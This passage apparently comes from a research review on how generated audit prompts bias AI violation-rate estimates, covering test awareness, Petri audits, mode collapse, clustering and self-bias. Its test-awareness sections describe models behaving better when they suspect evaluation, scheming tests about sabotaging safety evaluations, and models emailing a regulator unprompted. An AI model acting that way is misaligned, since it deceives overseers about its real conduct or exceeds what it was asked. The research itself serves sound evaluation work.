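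Even a set with the right mix of requests can give the wrong rate if the audited model behaves differently when it recognises an evaluation. This recognition is called test awareness. Suppose model A from the invented case breaks rules half as often when it recognises a test, and it recognises every generated prompt. Its rate on the generated set falls from 13.3% to about 6.7%. Reweighting the results to match real use corrects the mix but not the error in v(x), so it gives 1.35%, half the true rate of 2.7%.

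Williams and colleagues at OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own conversations and asked whether each was an evaluation or ordinary traffic. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in each group of traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of production conversations. The figure was 5.1% for simulated deployment. In this method, which they developed to forecast violation rates, a model writes new responses to real conversations.

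This gap doesn't isolate the effect of generated wording, because the evaluations included AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, and SWE-Bench, which is built from real software problems. Many of the evaluations also had formats that identified them as tests, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. The real conversations that GPT-5.2 misclassified as tests came mostly from people trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments.

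A model that can spot a test when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is being tested. Williams and colleagues therefore had a monitor read the reasoning that GPT-5.2 wrote before it answered. GPT-5.2 said it was in an alignment evaluation in 0.018% of real conversations and 26.8% of samples from tests for scheming, meaning covert pursuit of the model's own aims. Nearly all of the scheming samples with such statements came from one large dataset about sabotaging a safety evaluation, where the rate was 44%. In eight of the 15 scheming datasets, the monitor found no such statements, although GPT-5.2 labelled virtually every transcript in them as a test when asked.

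The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns that a model's silence is not evidence that it is unaware of being tested, so stated awareness is best treated as a lower bound on actual awareness. The model's developers still find the measure useful as a diagnostic. They compared how often the model stated awareness on safety evaluations and on deployment prompts, and the rates were similar except on a test of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards).

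It is better to compare an audit's rate of suspicion with the rate in deployment than to aim for zero, because real requests can also arouse suspicion. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more likely to mistake real conversations for tests if they were harmful or strange. When they gave it and Claude Haiku 4.5 harmful requests from WildChat, the models voiced suspicion about 1% of the time. If suspicion makes a model more careful, it sometimes does so in real use too, and a good audit should reproduce that effect. Fortune (2025) reported a much higher rate from Anthropic's testing, in which Sonnet 4.5 voiced suspicion in about 13% of transcripts from an automated assessment, but the comparison is rough because the two figures come from different kinds of conversation.

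### How Petri builds a scenario

Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, generates whole conversations instead of single prompts. An auditor starts it with a seed, a short instruction describing the situation to create. The current version has over 170 built-in seeds, according to its documentation, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*.

A generator, called the auditor model in Petri, then invents the setting and writes the user's messages. If the audited model tries to use a tool, such as a search or a file editor, the generator makes up the result. The generator reads each response before deciding what to send next, and it can roll the conversation back to try another approach. At the end, a judge scores the transcript for various kinds of misconduct.

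This design suits a search for failures, since the generator can keep adjusting until something goes wrong, but it doesn't measure how often failures occur in actual use. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) cautions that the scores are mainly meaningful relative to each other, because their absolute size depends on the "largely arbitrary" number of seeds that could provoke a given behaviour.

The 2.0 release tried to make the scenarios harder to recognise as tests. A classifier now checks each of the generator's messages and flags any that seem implausible for rewriting. Anthropic also rewrote the seeds to include more background, such as specific names and places, and to make opportunities for misconduct appear later and less obviously. On Claude models, the two changes together reduced stated test awareness by a median of 47.3%. The new seeds alone reduced it by 21.7% and the classifier alone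 by 37.2%. These are relative reductions, so a model that had voiced suspicion in 20% of transcripts would still do so in about 10.5%.

Neither change removes every clue. Anthropic distinguishes clues in the environment, such as inconsistent tool results, from clues in the task itself. A scenario that gives a model unusual power and access to secrets looks like a test however well the generator writes it, but removing those elements would change the behaviour being tested. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that in open-weight models, which anyone can download, awareness of being tested depended on how plausible the task was, not on how realistic the scenario was.

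Kissane and colleagues measured both kinds of clue using a realism win rate. A judge sees one audit transcript and one real transcript and must pick out the audit. The win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picks wrongly, so 50% would normally mean it can't tell them apart. In coding audits, standard Petri scored 4.6%. Giving the generator real system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model), tool definitions and code raised this to 32.8%. But in a scenario where the model could prevent its own shutdown, the same resources left the win rate near zero. Rewriting the seed raised it to 15.0%, and adding the resources to the new seed raised it only to 19.3%.

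Making individual messages more realistic doesn't necessarily make the whole conversation more realistic. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* reports a test in which Petri was given a prompt writer that imitated WildChat users. The first message's win rate rose from 23% to 47%, close to parity, but whole transcripts did no better than before. The judge still detected the harmful subject matter and an unnaturally neat storyline.

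A generator can avoid inventing a storyline by starting from a real one. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) had a generator continue real coding sessions. These audits had a win rate of 42%, compared with 29% for audits that a version of Petri built from scratch. The real sessions scored only 43% against other real sessions, so 50% isn't always the right benchmark.

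### Does recognition change what the model does?

The first results gave little sign that misconduct rises as audits become more realistic, as it should if test awareness made models behave much better. Anthropic found broadly similar rates of misconduct in most models before and after the changes in Petri 2.0. Unprompted drastic actions became less common in several models, probably because the models missed opportunities that were now better hidden. Kissane and colleagues found no significant change in how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated on coding tasks. But they note that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain whether it is being tested, and their improved audits were still fairly easy to identify.

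Later work found larger changes. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026), the generator drafted several versions of each message, and a copy of the audited model criticised them and chose the one that looked most like real use. The win rate rose for all four models, but the judge's score for concerning behaviour did not move in the same direction for all of them.

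| Audited model | Win rate, standard Petri | Win rate, revised messages | Concerning behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Fell |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Rose |

Less test awareness is only one possible explanation, because the revisions also changed the content of the requests. The audits became longer and more gradual, with fewer blunt demands, and they followed their seeds less closely. In standard audits, GPT-5.5 had scored badly largely because it took drastic steps that nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator. The realistic audits seldom created the situations that triggered those steps. Sonnet 4.6 more often went along with harm when it was part of routine work. In the terms used earlier, the researchers changed both Q and the model's awareness, so we can't tell from the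 results how much each contributed.

Ahlqvist and colleagues also tried using about the same amount of computation for longer audits with rollbacks. On the three models they tested this way, the worst conversations contained more concerning behaviour than the realistic audits did, but were also much easier to recognise as tests. An auditor who only wants to find failures may reasonably prefer the longer audits.

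To isolate the effect of awareness, researchers need to keep the request the same and intervene on the model. One method is steering, which strengthens or weakens particular patterns in a model's internal activity. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes how Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5. Suppressing patterns linked to fake or suspicious content made the model mention tests less and misbehave more, which suggests that the original tests overstated how well the model behaves.

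*The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) found less consistent results. Weakening test awareness in the model Qwen3 raised its compliance with realistic requests from 20.1% to 41.8%. But strengthening awareness could also increase compliance, even with harmful requests, which the researchers describe as a possible "please-the-examiner" effect. If steering in either direction can raise compliance, some of the increase may come from disturbing the model rather than from changing its beliefs about being tested.

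*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews experiments on whether models behave differently when they say they are being tested, and their results also differ. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff compared responses with and without such statements, and also inserted text into the models' reasoning. They found a limited effect on how open-weight models answered benchmarks. Aranguri and Bloom found that stated awareness made Kimi K2.5 refuse more often on FORTRESS, a benchmark about risks to national security and public safety. These findings are compatible if the effect varies between models and between tests.

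The effect may also depend on what kind of test the model thinks it is taking. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) links compliance to the belief that a test measures capabilities, where a refusal would presumably count as a failure. The effect also depends on the rule under audit, since extra refusals lower the violation rate for a rule against dangerous help but raise it for a rule against refusing harmless requests.

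Discarding every transcript in which the model mentions a test would miss any change in behaviour that the model doesn't put into words. Schoen and colleagues, whose work the same review covers, trained models on invented documents about how evaluations are designed. The models then scored as safer on safety benchmarks without mentioning a test. Discarding transcripts would also change the mix of requests, because models voice suspicion most often when a scenario is strange or harmful. Violations may be most likely in those scenarios.

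## How does repetition in generated prompt sets distort the estimate?

A language model asked many times for the same kind of text tends to repeat a few typical outputs, which researchers call mode collapse. A set of 1,000 generated prompts may then contain only a few dozen distinct requests. Near-copies add little information, so the estimated violation rate is less precise than it would be with 1,000 distinct requests. The generator may also miss some kinds of request entirely, which biases the estimate, and generating more prompts in the same way doesn't remove that bias.

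### Why models return to the same outputs

A language model first learns to predict a huge body of text. Developers then usually apply preference training, in which people rate responses and the model learns to produce highly rated ones. A penalty keeps it close to the reference model it started from. If p_ref(y) is the reference model's probability of output y, r(y) is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result of this training is

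p(y) ∝ p_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters prefer familiar text even when it is no better. Suppose the reward is true quality plus α log p_ref(y), where α measures the preference for typical text. The formula becomes

p(y) ∝ p_ref(y)^γ exp(r_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Training therefore raises the probabilities of equally good outputs to a power above one, which makes common outputs more common. With a power of 4, a 60/40 split between two topics becomes about 84/16. The share of rare outputs falls by a much larger factor. Suppose the reference model wrote requests in the real proportions from the opening example, with 70% everyday, 25% sensitive and 5% borderline. If each kind were a single output, a power of 4 would change the mix to 98.4% everyday requests, 1.6% sensitive requests and one borderline request in about 39,000.

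To test for this preference, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of responses that raters had judged equally correct. The more typical responses tended to get higher helpfulness ratings, and the estimate of α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the reference model. But the researchers fitted α to the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word), while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole output. The result therefore supports the direction of the effect but doesn't show how large the power is.

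Preference training is also only part of the cause. In the same paper, most of the drop in a diversity score for poems came earlier, when the developers trained the base model to imitate example answers. The score fell from 45.4% to 20.8% at that stage, and then to 10.8% after preference training.

The chat format also contributes to repetition. Chat models receive each message inside a template, with markers that show who is speaking. *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) compared five open models with and without the template on nine tasks. Removing it increased diversity in 41 of the 45 comparisons. Requests for random news produced headlines overwhelmingly about science with the template, but a mix of sport, health, politics and other topics without it. An auditor who uses a commercial model through its chat interface usually can't remove the template.

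Two studies from 2026 found heavy repetition in text written by language models, although both measured creative writing, not audit prompts. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models, using requests as plain as "Write a story". A lighthouse appeared in 51.2% of the stories, and at least one of 11 words, such as "Elias", "keeper" and "clockmaker", appeared in 88.3%. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (Matthews and Hamilton, 2026) generated 1.1 million poems with 16 models and found that every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems.

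A preference for typical text is unlikely to fully explain the lighthouse stories. The name Elias is about 900 times as frequent in them as in contemporary novels, and it is rare in the web text used to train OLMo 3, a model with public training data. Only 3.8% of the stories in OLMo's later training contained any of the 11 words, though the share was higher in the preference data (8.0%) than in the example answers (3.0%). A small part of the training data may therefore have had a large influence. In an audit, the requests a generator produces most often may not be the ones that users send most often.

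Exam questions are closer to test prompts. In *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*, Lingo and Chhajer (2026) had GPT-5-mini write 200 batches of five items, writing each batch with no record of the earlier ones. In the last 50 batches, 34% of the exam questions were near-duplicates of questions from the first 50. The figure was 8.4% for creative writing prompts and 4% for packaging ideas, so how much the model repeats itself depends heavily on the subject.

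Different models can also give similar answers. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests. They compared the answers using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, on a scale where 1 means the same meaning. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

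These figures look less extreme when compared with a suitable baseline. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that answers to the same request had a median similarity of about 0.7 even when they expressed different ideas. Ordinary pairs of answers still exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as those pairs, so some convergence remains. But neither team had a usable set of human answers, so we can't tell from these studies whether people would have converged less.

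### Near-duplicates shrink the sample

When prompts fall into clusters of similar requests, the audited model tends to pass or fail a whole cluster together. If n prompts form clusters of m, they are worth about

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent prompts. The within-cluster correlation, ρ, measures how alike the verdicts in a cluster are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than verdicts from different clusters, and 1 if every prompt in a cluster gets the same verdict. The denominator is the design effect.

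Suppose 1,000 prompts form 50 clusters of 20, with a correlation of 0.5 within each cluster. The design effect is 10.5, so the set gives about as much precision as 95 independent prompts. If the violation rate is 13.3%, the 95% margin of error is about 6.8 points, compared with 2.1 points for 1,000 independent prompts.

Doubling every cluster to 40 prompts would barely help, because the 2,000 prompts would provide only about as much information as 98 independent prompts. The effective number can't exceed 50/0.5, or 100, however many prompts the auditor adds to these 50 clusters. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) derives the same kind of limit for a judge that rates one answer repeatedly. An auditor with money for more prompts should therefore spend it on new clusters.

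Even a weak correlation matters when clusters are large. Kaur calculates that with clusters of 25 prompts and a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size is only 29% of the nominal size. The 520 failure-free prompts discussed earlier would then count as about 153, and the upper limit on the failure rate would rise from 0.57% to about 1.9%. Kaur treats substituting the effective size for the nominal size as a first approximation and recommends modelling the correlation directly.

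Correlations can be much stronger when many questions come from one rule. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark about industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions per rule and a within-rule correlation of about 0.9. Its design effect is about 40, which leaves the equivalent of 127 to 133 independent questions. Accounting for this correlation increases the margin of error for a model that scores 75% from 1.2 to 7.5 points and makes three leading models statistically indistinguishable. An audit with many prompt variations on one clause has the same structure, although *DiagnosticIQ* doesn't test safety.

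Clustering can also make it harder to distinguish two models that answer the same prompts. The relevant correlation is between the differences in their scores, and it can be low even if both models' scores are strongly clustered. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) examined nine pairs of models ranked next to each other on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. The test had too few questions to separate four of the pairs without a correction for clustering by subject, and too few to separate six with it.

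Auditors can allow for clusters of unequal size by using clustered standard errors. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives the formula

SE² = SE₀² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄)

where SE₀ is the ordinary standard error, s_ic is the score on prompt i in cluster c, and s̄ is the average score. The added sum is large when prompts in the same cluster tend to score above or below average together.

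The formula requires the auditor to know which prompts belong together. If the generator worked from a list of topics, the auditor can treat each topic as a cluster. Otherwise, the auditor can use software to look for clusters in the prompts' embeddings, as *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) does for widely used benchmarks. The correction also works poorly with few clusters. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) notes that clustered standard errors are then usually too small, and that a sample from only one source can't be used to estimate the variation between sources. An audit with hundreds of prompts on each of five topics may therefore still report too narrow an interval.

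### Missing kinds of request bias the rate

Correcting for clustering widens the interval but doesn't move its centre, so it doesn't fix the error that arises when the generator omits a kind of request. Suppose a set matches the opening example except that it contains no borderline requests, which make up 5% of real use. Model A's rate on the remaining requests is (0.70 × 1% + 0.25 × 4%) / 0.95, or about 1.8%, compared with its true rate of 2.7%. With only 1,000 independent prompts, the usual 95% interval would be about 1.0% to 2.6%, which excludes the true rate.

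If a share s of real use is missing and the set represents everything else correctly, the error is

R(Q) − R(P) = s (R_present − R_missing)

where the two rates on the right are those for the kinds of request that are present and missing. In the example, this is 5% × (1.8% − 20%), or about −0.9 points. The auditor can't measure R_missing without testing those requests. Someone who knows only that 5% of use is missing can say that the true rate lies between 1.7% and 6.7%, depending on whether the model never or always breaks a rule on the missing requests.

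Mode collapse could cause a similar error without removing anything completely. The sharpened mixture described earlier, with 98.4% everyday requests, would give model A a rate of about 1.05%. The opening example had the opposite error, because the instruction to test a rule filled the set with borderline requests. Both effects may occur at once, so we can't tell from repetition alone whether the measured rate is too high or too low.

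Some gaps come from the way the generator works. In *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, every generated question could be answered from the documents used to generate it, but nearly half of the questions gathered from users needed live information or an explicit refusal to answer. Generating more questions from the same documents would not have tested either case.

Removing duplicates doesn't add the kinds of prompts that are missing from a set, and it can change the proportions of the kinds that are there. For *The Supportiveness-Safety Tradeoff in LLM Well-Being Agents* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro wrote 40 candidate messages on each of four topics, such as loneliness and substance use. One researcher removed near-duplicates and unrealistic messages and kept 20 per topic. This is sensible for a small set meant to cover varied situations. But if users send one kind of message far more often than another,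 an auditor who wants to estimate a violation rate must then weight each kind by how often users send it.

### Why a diverse set may not be representative

The simplest diversity score based on embeddings is one minus the average similarity between pairs of prompts. It gives no direct indication of how many different requests a set contains. The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng proposed in 2023, comes closer. Software builds a table of the similarities between all n prompts, with 1 for identical prompts, and divides every entry by n. If the eigenvalues of this table (numbers that show how its variation divides among independent directions) are λ₁, λ₂ and so on, the score is

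Vendi = exp(−Σ λ_i log λ_i)

A set of identical prompts scores 1, and a set of n prompts with nothing in common scores n. A set divided between two wholly different topics scores 2 if the topics are equally common, 1.96 if the split is 60/40, and about 1.6 if it is 84/16.

The opening example shows why a high score doesn't make a set representative. Suppose for simplicity that requests of the same kind are identical and requests of different kinds have nothing in common.

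| Set of requests | Everyday | Sensitive | Borderline | Vendi score | Model A violates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 70% | 25% | 5% | 2.1 | 2.7% |
| Equal shares | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 3.0 | 8.3% |
| Generated set | 10% | 30% | 60% | 2.5 | 13.3% |
| Real shares reversed | 5% | 25% | 70% | 2.1 | 15.1% |

The most diverse set gives a rate three times too high. The last set has the same Vendi score as real use but the largest error, so matching the diversity of real use doesn't make the estimate accurate. The Vendi score depends on how evenly requests are spread over different kinds, not on which kinds are common.

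Diversity scores can also rise without new ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors on 12 topics, using a plain request and five alternatives. They measured diversity by effective rank, which is closely related to the Vendi score. Telling the models to act as a poet known for startling images raised the effective rank of the pooled answers from 43.7 to 120.2. But when another model labelled the idea in each answer, the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The labelling model couldn't classify many of the answers, so the count of ideas is also uncertain.

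A more useful question is whether a set is as diverse as its target population. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, compare the chance that two outputs from the model match with the chance that two human responses match:

R = Σ q(y)² / Σ p(y)²

Here q is the model's distribution and p is the target. A ratio above 1 indicates mode collapse, and one below 1 indicates over-dispersion, in which the model varies more than the people it should imitate. If the true split between two topics is 60/40 and the model's is 84/16, the ratio is about 1.4.

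On three large opinion surveys, three of the four models tested had median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92. For computer programs, the researchers measured structural similarity instead of exact matches. Two models produced less varied programs than people did, and two produced more varied ones. Qwen3.5-4B gave too narrow a range of survey answers but too wide a range of programs. Audit prompts could also vary too little or too much. The generated questions in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, for example, were over-dispersed.

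A ratio of 1 still doesn't prove that the set has the right mix of topics, because a 40/60 split between two topics gives the same chance of a match as a 60/40 split.

### How well do the remedies work?

Matthews and Hamilton argue that models showing mode collapse can write varied text but avoid doing so, and they call these models lazy rather than incapable. Each model rhymed at least 3,794 different words, yet the most common 1% of its rhyming pairs made up 31% to 50% of its rhymes. In a much smaller collection of published human poems, the most common 1% made up 12%. The researchers advise people who want varied text to request specific, unusual content.

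A generator that can write a rare request may do so when asked, which is encouraging for a stress test. An estimate, however, depends on how often the generator writes each request. If the chance that a prompt makes a given kind of request is one in 39,000, a set of 1,000 prompts will almost certainly lack it, even if the model is able to write it.

Raising the temperature, a setting that makes less likely tokens more probable, offers limited help because high values tend to produce incoherent text. Jiang and colleagues tried a temperature of 2.0 with min-p, a filter that removes very unlikely tokens. Extreme repetition fell, but 61.2% of pairs of answers still had a similarity above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that this is a weak test of what sampling settings can do, since human ratings had shown no diversity benefit from min-p. But Yun and colleagues found that chat templates reduced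 diversity even at high temperatures.

**Asking for several candidates with their probabilities** has produced larger gains in diversity. Zhang, Yu and colleagues ask the model for, say, five jokes and the probability of each. Across poems, stories and jokes, this produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as asking for one at a time. On the model whose poems lost most of their diversity in training, the method retained 66.8% of the base model's diversity, while direct requests retained 23.8%.

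Much of the benefit may come from asking for a list. On a four-point scale, human raters scored the diversity of jokes at 1.83 for single requests, 2.93 for plain lists and 3.01 for lists with probabilities, although the probabilities helped more with poems. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no consistent advantage in asking for probabilities over asking for all the answers. On simple questions with many correct answers, GPT-4o gave 92.8% of the correct answers in up to 100 attempts when asked for all of them, but 77.6% with the original instruction to give probabilities.

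Using the stated probabilities as weights in an audit would be risky. Zhang, Yu and colleagues found that Claude 4 Sonnet's probabilities for naming each US state were close to the states' frequencies in a large body of training text. The frequency of a topic in such text does not measure how often users ask about it.

**A memory of earlier batches** keeps the generator from starting from scratch each time. Lingo and Chhajer store every accepted item and reject a new one if its similarity to any of them exceeds 0.85. They also show the generator recent items to avoid and categories that need more examples. Together, these steps reduced near-duplication between early and late exam questions from 34% to zero, but near-duplication is measured with the same threshold as the filter, so the filter guarantees this result. With Claude Haiku 4.5, showing the generator what to avoid and what to add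 reduced the share of packaging ideas that the filter rejected from 30.1% to 11.0%.

Their system also discards ideas that the generator considers obvious. This rule would have removed 852 of 1,000 unfiltered packaging ideas, and 826 of those 852 were not near-duplicates of anything earlier. That may be useful for inventing packaging, but an auditor who used the same rule to estimate a violation rate could discard the ordinary requests that make up most real use.

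**Attribute conditioning** gives the generator a persona, a product feature or a writing style for each prompt. In *Useful Diversity or Hallucinated Variety?*, instructions about sentence form increased the variety of word pairs in shopping queries, while personas and product attributes alone barely changed it. The instructions made queries from Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 much more varied, but made those from Qwen3 more repetitive.

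Generated prompts can vary on the surface while their deeper patterns stay the same. Asthana, Ion and Collins Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, had GPT-5.6 Terra write tutoring conversations based on scenarios from real records. The conversations scored 97.3 on a scale from 0 to 100, where 0 means that a classifier can't tell them from real ones. Using a separate model trained to plan the sequence of moves, such as hints and explanations, lowered the score to 81.1, but the conversations were still easy to tell from real ones. *PQR* (2026) found a trade-off between diversity and realism in shopping questions designed to make an assistant fail. Methods that rewrote individual questions came closer to real shoppers' diversity but produced less realistic questions, while methods that rewrote the generator's instructions did the reverse. Combining the two gave a better balance.

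**Using several generators** can reduce the influence of any one model's habits. *CASTLE* (2026), a safety benchmark about students, rotates among four models from different developers for this reason. The poetry study offers some support, since the Gemma models used the word "plea" in 26% to 53% of their poems and no other model used it in more than 2%. The models in that study also wrote the requests for poems, and each model's requests averaged between 10 and 69 words. Jiang and colleagues warn, however, that models with similar training may omit the same kinds of prompts. Even if they don't, mixing generators only averages how often they produce each kind of prompt, and that average need not match real use.

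**Fine-tuning**, or further training on examples from the target population, is the only one of these remedies aimed directly at the right frequencies. Skobelev and colleagues trained their four models on real survey answers. With more than about 3,000 examples, every model's median ratio was within 10% of the ideal value of 1 on all three surveys. On programs, training moved both the over-dispersed and the collapsed models towards 1. They also proved that the gap between the model's and the target's chances of a match can't exceed the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, so a model that learns the target closely enough must also have the right diversity.

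Training on a small set of examples can move a model further from the right diversity. Qwen3.5-2B started closest to the right diversity on the surveys, but its ratio on one survey rose to 2.22 early in training before recovering. The experiments used survey questions with fixed answer options, and open-ended requests may need far more examples. The main obstacle for an outside auditor is that these examples have to be real requests from the target population. An auditor who had 3,000 such requests could also use them to test the audited model directly.

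## Does a model score better on prompts it wrote itself?

The model that writes the prompts is sometimes the model being audited, as GPT-4.1 was in SpecEval, or a close relative of it. Self-bias is the effect this has on the audited model's score. Models usually score higher on tests they wrote themselves in translation, mathematics and general knowledge, and much of the advantage comes from also grading the answers or supplying the answer key. There is less evidence from safety tests, and it is mixed.

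### Self-bias in translation tests

Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write texts for a translation test, 200 for each language direction. All three models then translated every text. The main results concern translation into English from Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo, languages in which the models are less proficient. The researchers ranked the three translations of each text, with 1 as the best, and defined a model's self-bias as

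bias = average rank on its own test − average rank on the other models' tests

A negative value means that the model ranks better on its own test than on its rivals' tests.

| Role of the model | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the texts | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Judges translations of human-written texts | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |
| Writes the texts and judges the translations | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

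The scores in the first row came from a separate program trained to grade translations. When the models both wrote the tests and scored the results, each one came first on its own test. Claude's average rank, for instance, was 1.12 on its own test and 1.67 on the other two.

Xu and colleagues conclude that the two biases compound, since every model favours itself more when it both writes and judges than when it only writes. But for Gemini and GPT-4.1, judging alone produced a larger bias than doing both. The judging test used different texts, so the rows are not strictly comparable and don't show how the two biases combine, though they do suggest that judging produces more bias than writing.

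The definition has a weakness because the other models' tests are not neutral. Suppose three models are equally good, and two write tests that favour themselves while the third writes a fair one. The third model will rank worse on the other models' tests than on its own, so the formula gives it a negative score too. Xu and colleagues therefore call their measure relative self-preference.

### Why the advantage arises, and when it fades

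Part of the bias came from asking each model for a reference translation along with the text, which encouraged it to write texts it could translate. On MetricX, where lower scores are better, Gemini's Bemba test scored 2.73 when Gemini wrote both the text and the reference, and 8.49 when it wrote only the text. An audit could have a similar problem if the generator writes a rubric or an ideal answer with each prompt and avoids cases it finds hard to resolve.

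Self-bias persisted when the models wrote only the texts. Xu and colleagues attribute this remaining bias to each model's writing habits. A model's texts resembled each other more than they resembled other models' texts, even across topics. In the extreme case, 22.3% of Gemini's texts broke down into repeated phrases, compared with 5.8% of GPT-4.1's and none of Claude's. Gemini removed the repetition more often than the other models did when translating these texts of its own from Bemba. The repetition remained in 81% of Gemini's translations, compared with 87% of GPT-4.1's and 95% of Claude's.

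The researchers then tried a diversity filter, which kept the 50 texts out of 200 that were least similar to the model's other texts. Self-bias went from −0.207 with a random 50 to −0.170 with the filter for Gemini, from −0.240 to −0.195 for GPT-4.1, and from −0.053 to +0.045 for Claude. The filter can't remove a judge's preference for its own work, and when the models also judged, it helped Gemini but made almost no difference to the other two.

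The bias was much weaker when the models wrote in English. For translation from English into Bemba and Aymara, the combined scores ranged from −0.15 to +0.14. Xu and colleagues suggest that models write more varied text in languages they handle well, which leaves fewer distinctive patterns for a model to exploit. A test can also be too easy to reveal self-bias. On translation from Chinese to English, the average scores were all above 5.5 out of 6, which left little room for self-bias to raise them. An audit of a rule that models rarely break would have the same problem.

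To check a task other than translation, the researchers had the models write open-ended requests in the style of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers, and judge the responses. Gemini and Claude showed almost no self-bias in English or Korean, but scored −0.385 and −0.180 in Bemba. GPT-4.1 scored −0.205 in English and −0.208 in Korean, close to its −0.218 in Bemba, although the paper describes self-bias in the two high-resource languages as near zero. Part of GPT-4.1's English score may be due to ties, since both rivals also ranked better on its test than on the others. Even so, an auditor can't assume that writing prompts in English removes self-bias.

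### Silencer and the sources of self-bias

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, compared model-generated tests with human-made ones. They divided each model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a group of reference models to adjust for differences in test difficulty. Self-bias is this ratio on the model's own test minus the ratio on a human benchmark, so a positive value here means an inflated score. Across seven models, self-bias averaged 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding.

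The researchers then measured three possible sources separately.

| Source | How they isolated it | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar wording | The model rephrases human questions | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Favoured topics | Another model rephrases and answers the model's questions | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Wrong answer key | The model supplies the answers to human questions | 0.092 | 0.055 |

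The answer key matters most because a model that makes a mistake when writing the key tends to repeat it when taking the test, and the wrong answer is then marked correct. The human benchmark was an imperfect baseline because some models had probably seen its questions in training, which inflated their scores on it and made the generated tests look biased against them.

Yuan and colleagues propose a method, Silencer, that addresses each source of self-bias. The generators pool their lists of topics, rephrase one another's questions, and reconsider their answer keys after seeing the other models' answers. In mathematics, these steps together reduced self-bias only from 0.121 to 0.100. Combining questions from several generators reduced it to 0.022, and giving more weight to generators whose results agreed with the combined test reduced it to 0.014. Much of that improvement probably occurred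 because each model wrote a smaller share of the questions it answered. But the combined test was also more accurate, as the correlation between models' scores on the generated and human tests rose from 0.79 to 0.94.

Both papers measure how good or correct the answers are, not how often models break rules. Most audits have no answer key, and the nearest equivalent is a rubric or a judge's reading of the rule. A model that misreads a rule could write a rubric based on the misreading, follow it and pass. If someone else writes the rubric and judges the answers, the audit has no equivalent of the largest source of bias in Silencer, and only the wording and topics of the prompts can still cause bias.

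### What could carry over to an audit

The error formula from the opening section can be rewritten for a particular generator g and audited model m:

R_m(Q_g) − R_m(P) = Cov_P(Q_g(x)/P(x), v_m(x))

The right-hand side is a covariance across real requests, and the formula assumes that every generated prompt could also occur in real use. The covariance is positive if the generator over-represents the requests on which the model tends to break the rule, and negative if it under-represents them. If over- and under-representation are uncorrelated with the model's tendency to break the rule, the error is zero, even if the mix of prompts is very different from real use. This lack of correlation is less plausible when the generator and the audited model are the same, because the same influences shaped both the prompts and the answers.

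Shared blind spots are the clearest example. A model that fails to recognise a kind of request as dangerous may both leave it out of the test prompts it writes and handle it badly. Suppose such requests make up 5% of real use. The model that wrote the prompts breaks the rule on 40% of them and an unrelated model on 10%, while both break it on 2% of everything else. Their true violation rates are 3.9% and 2.4%, but a test without those requests gives 2% for both. The test understates the rate by 1.9 points for the model that wrote the prompts and by 0.4 points for the other.

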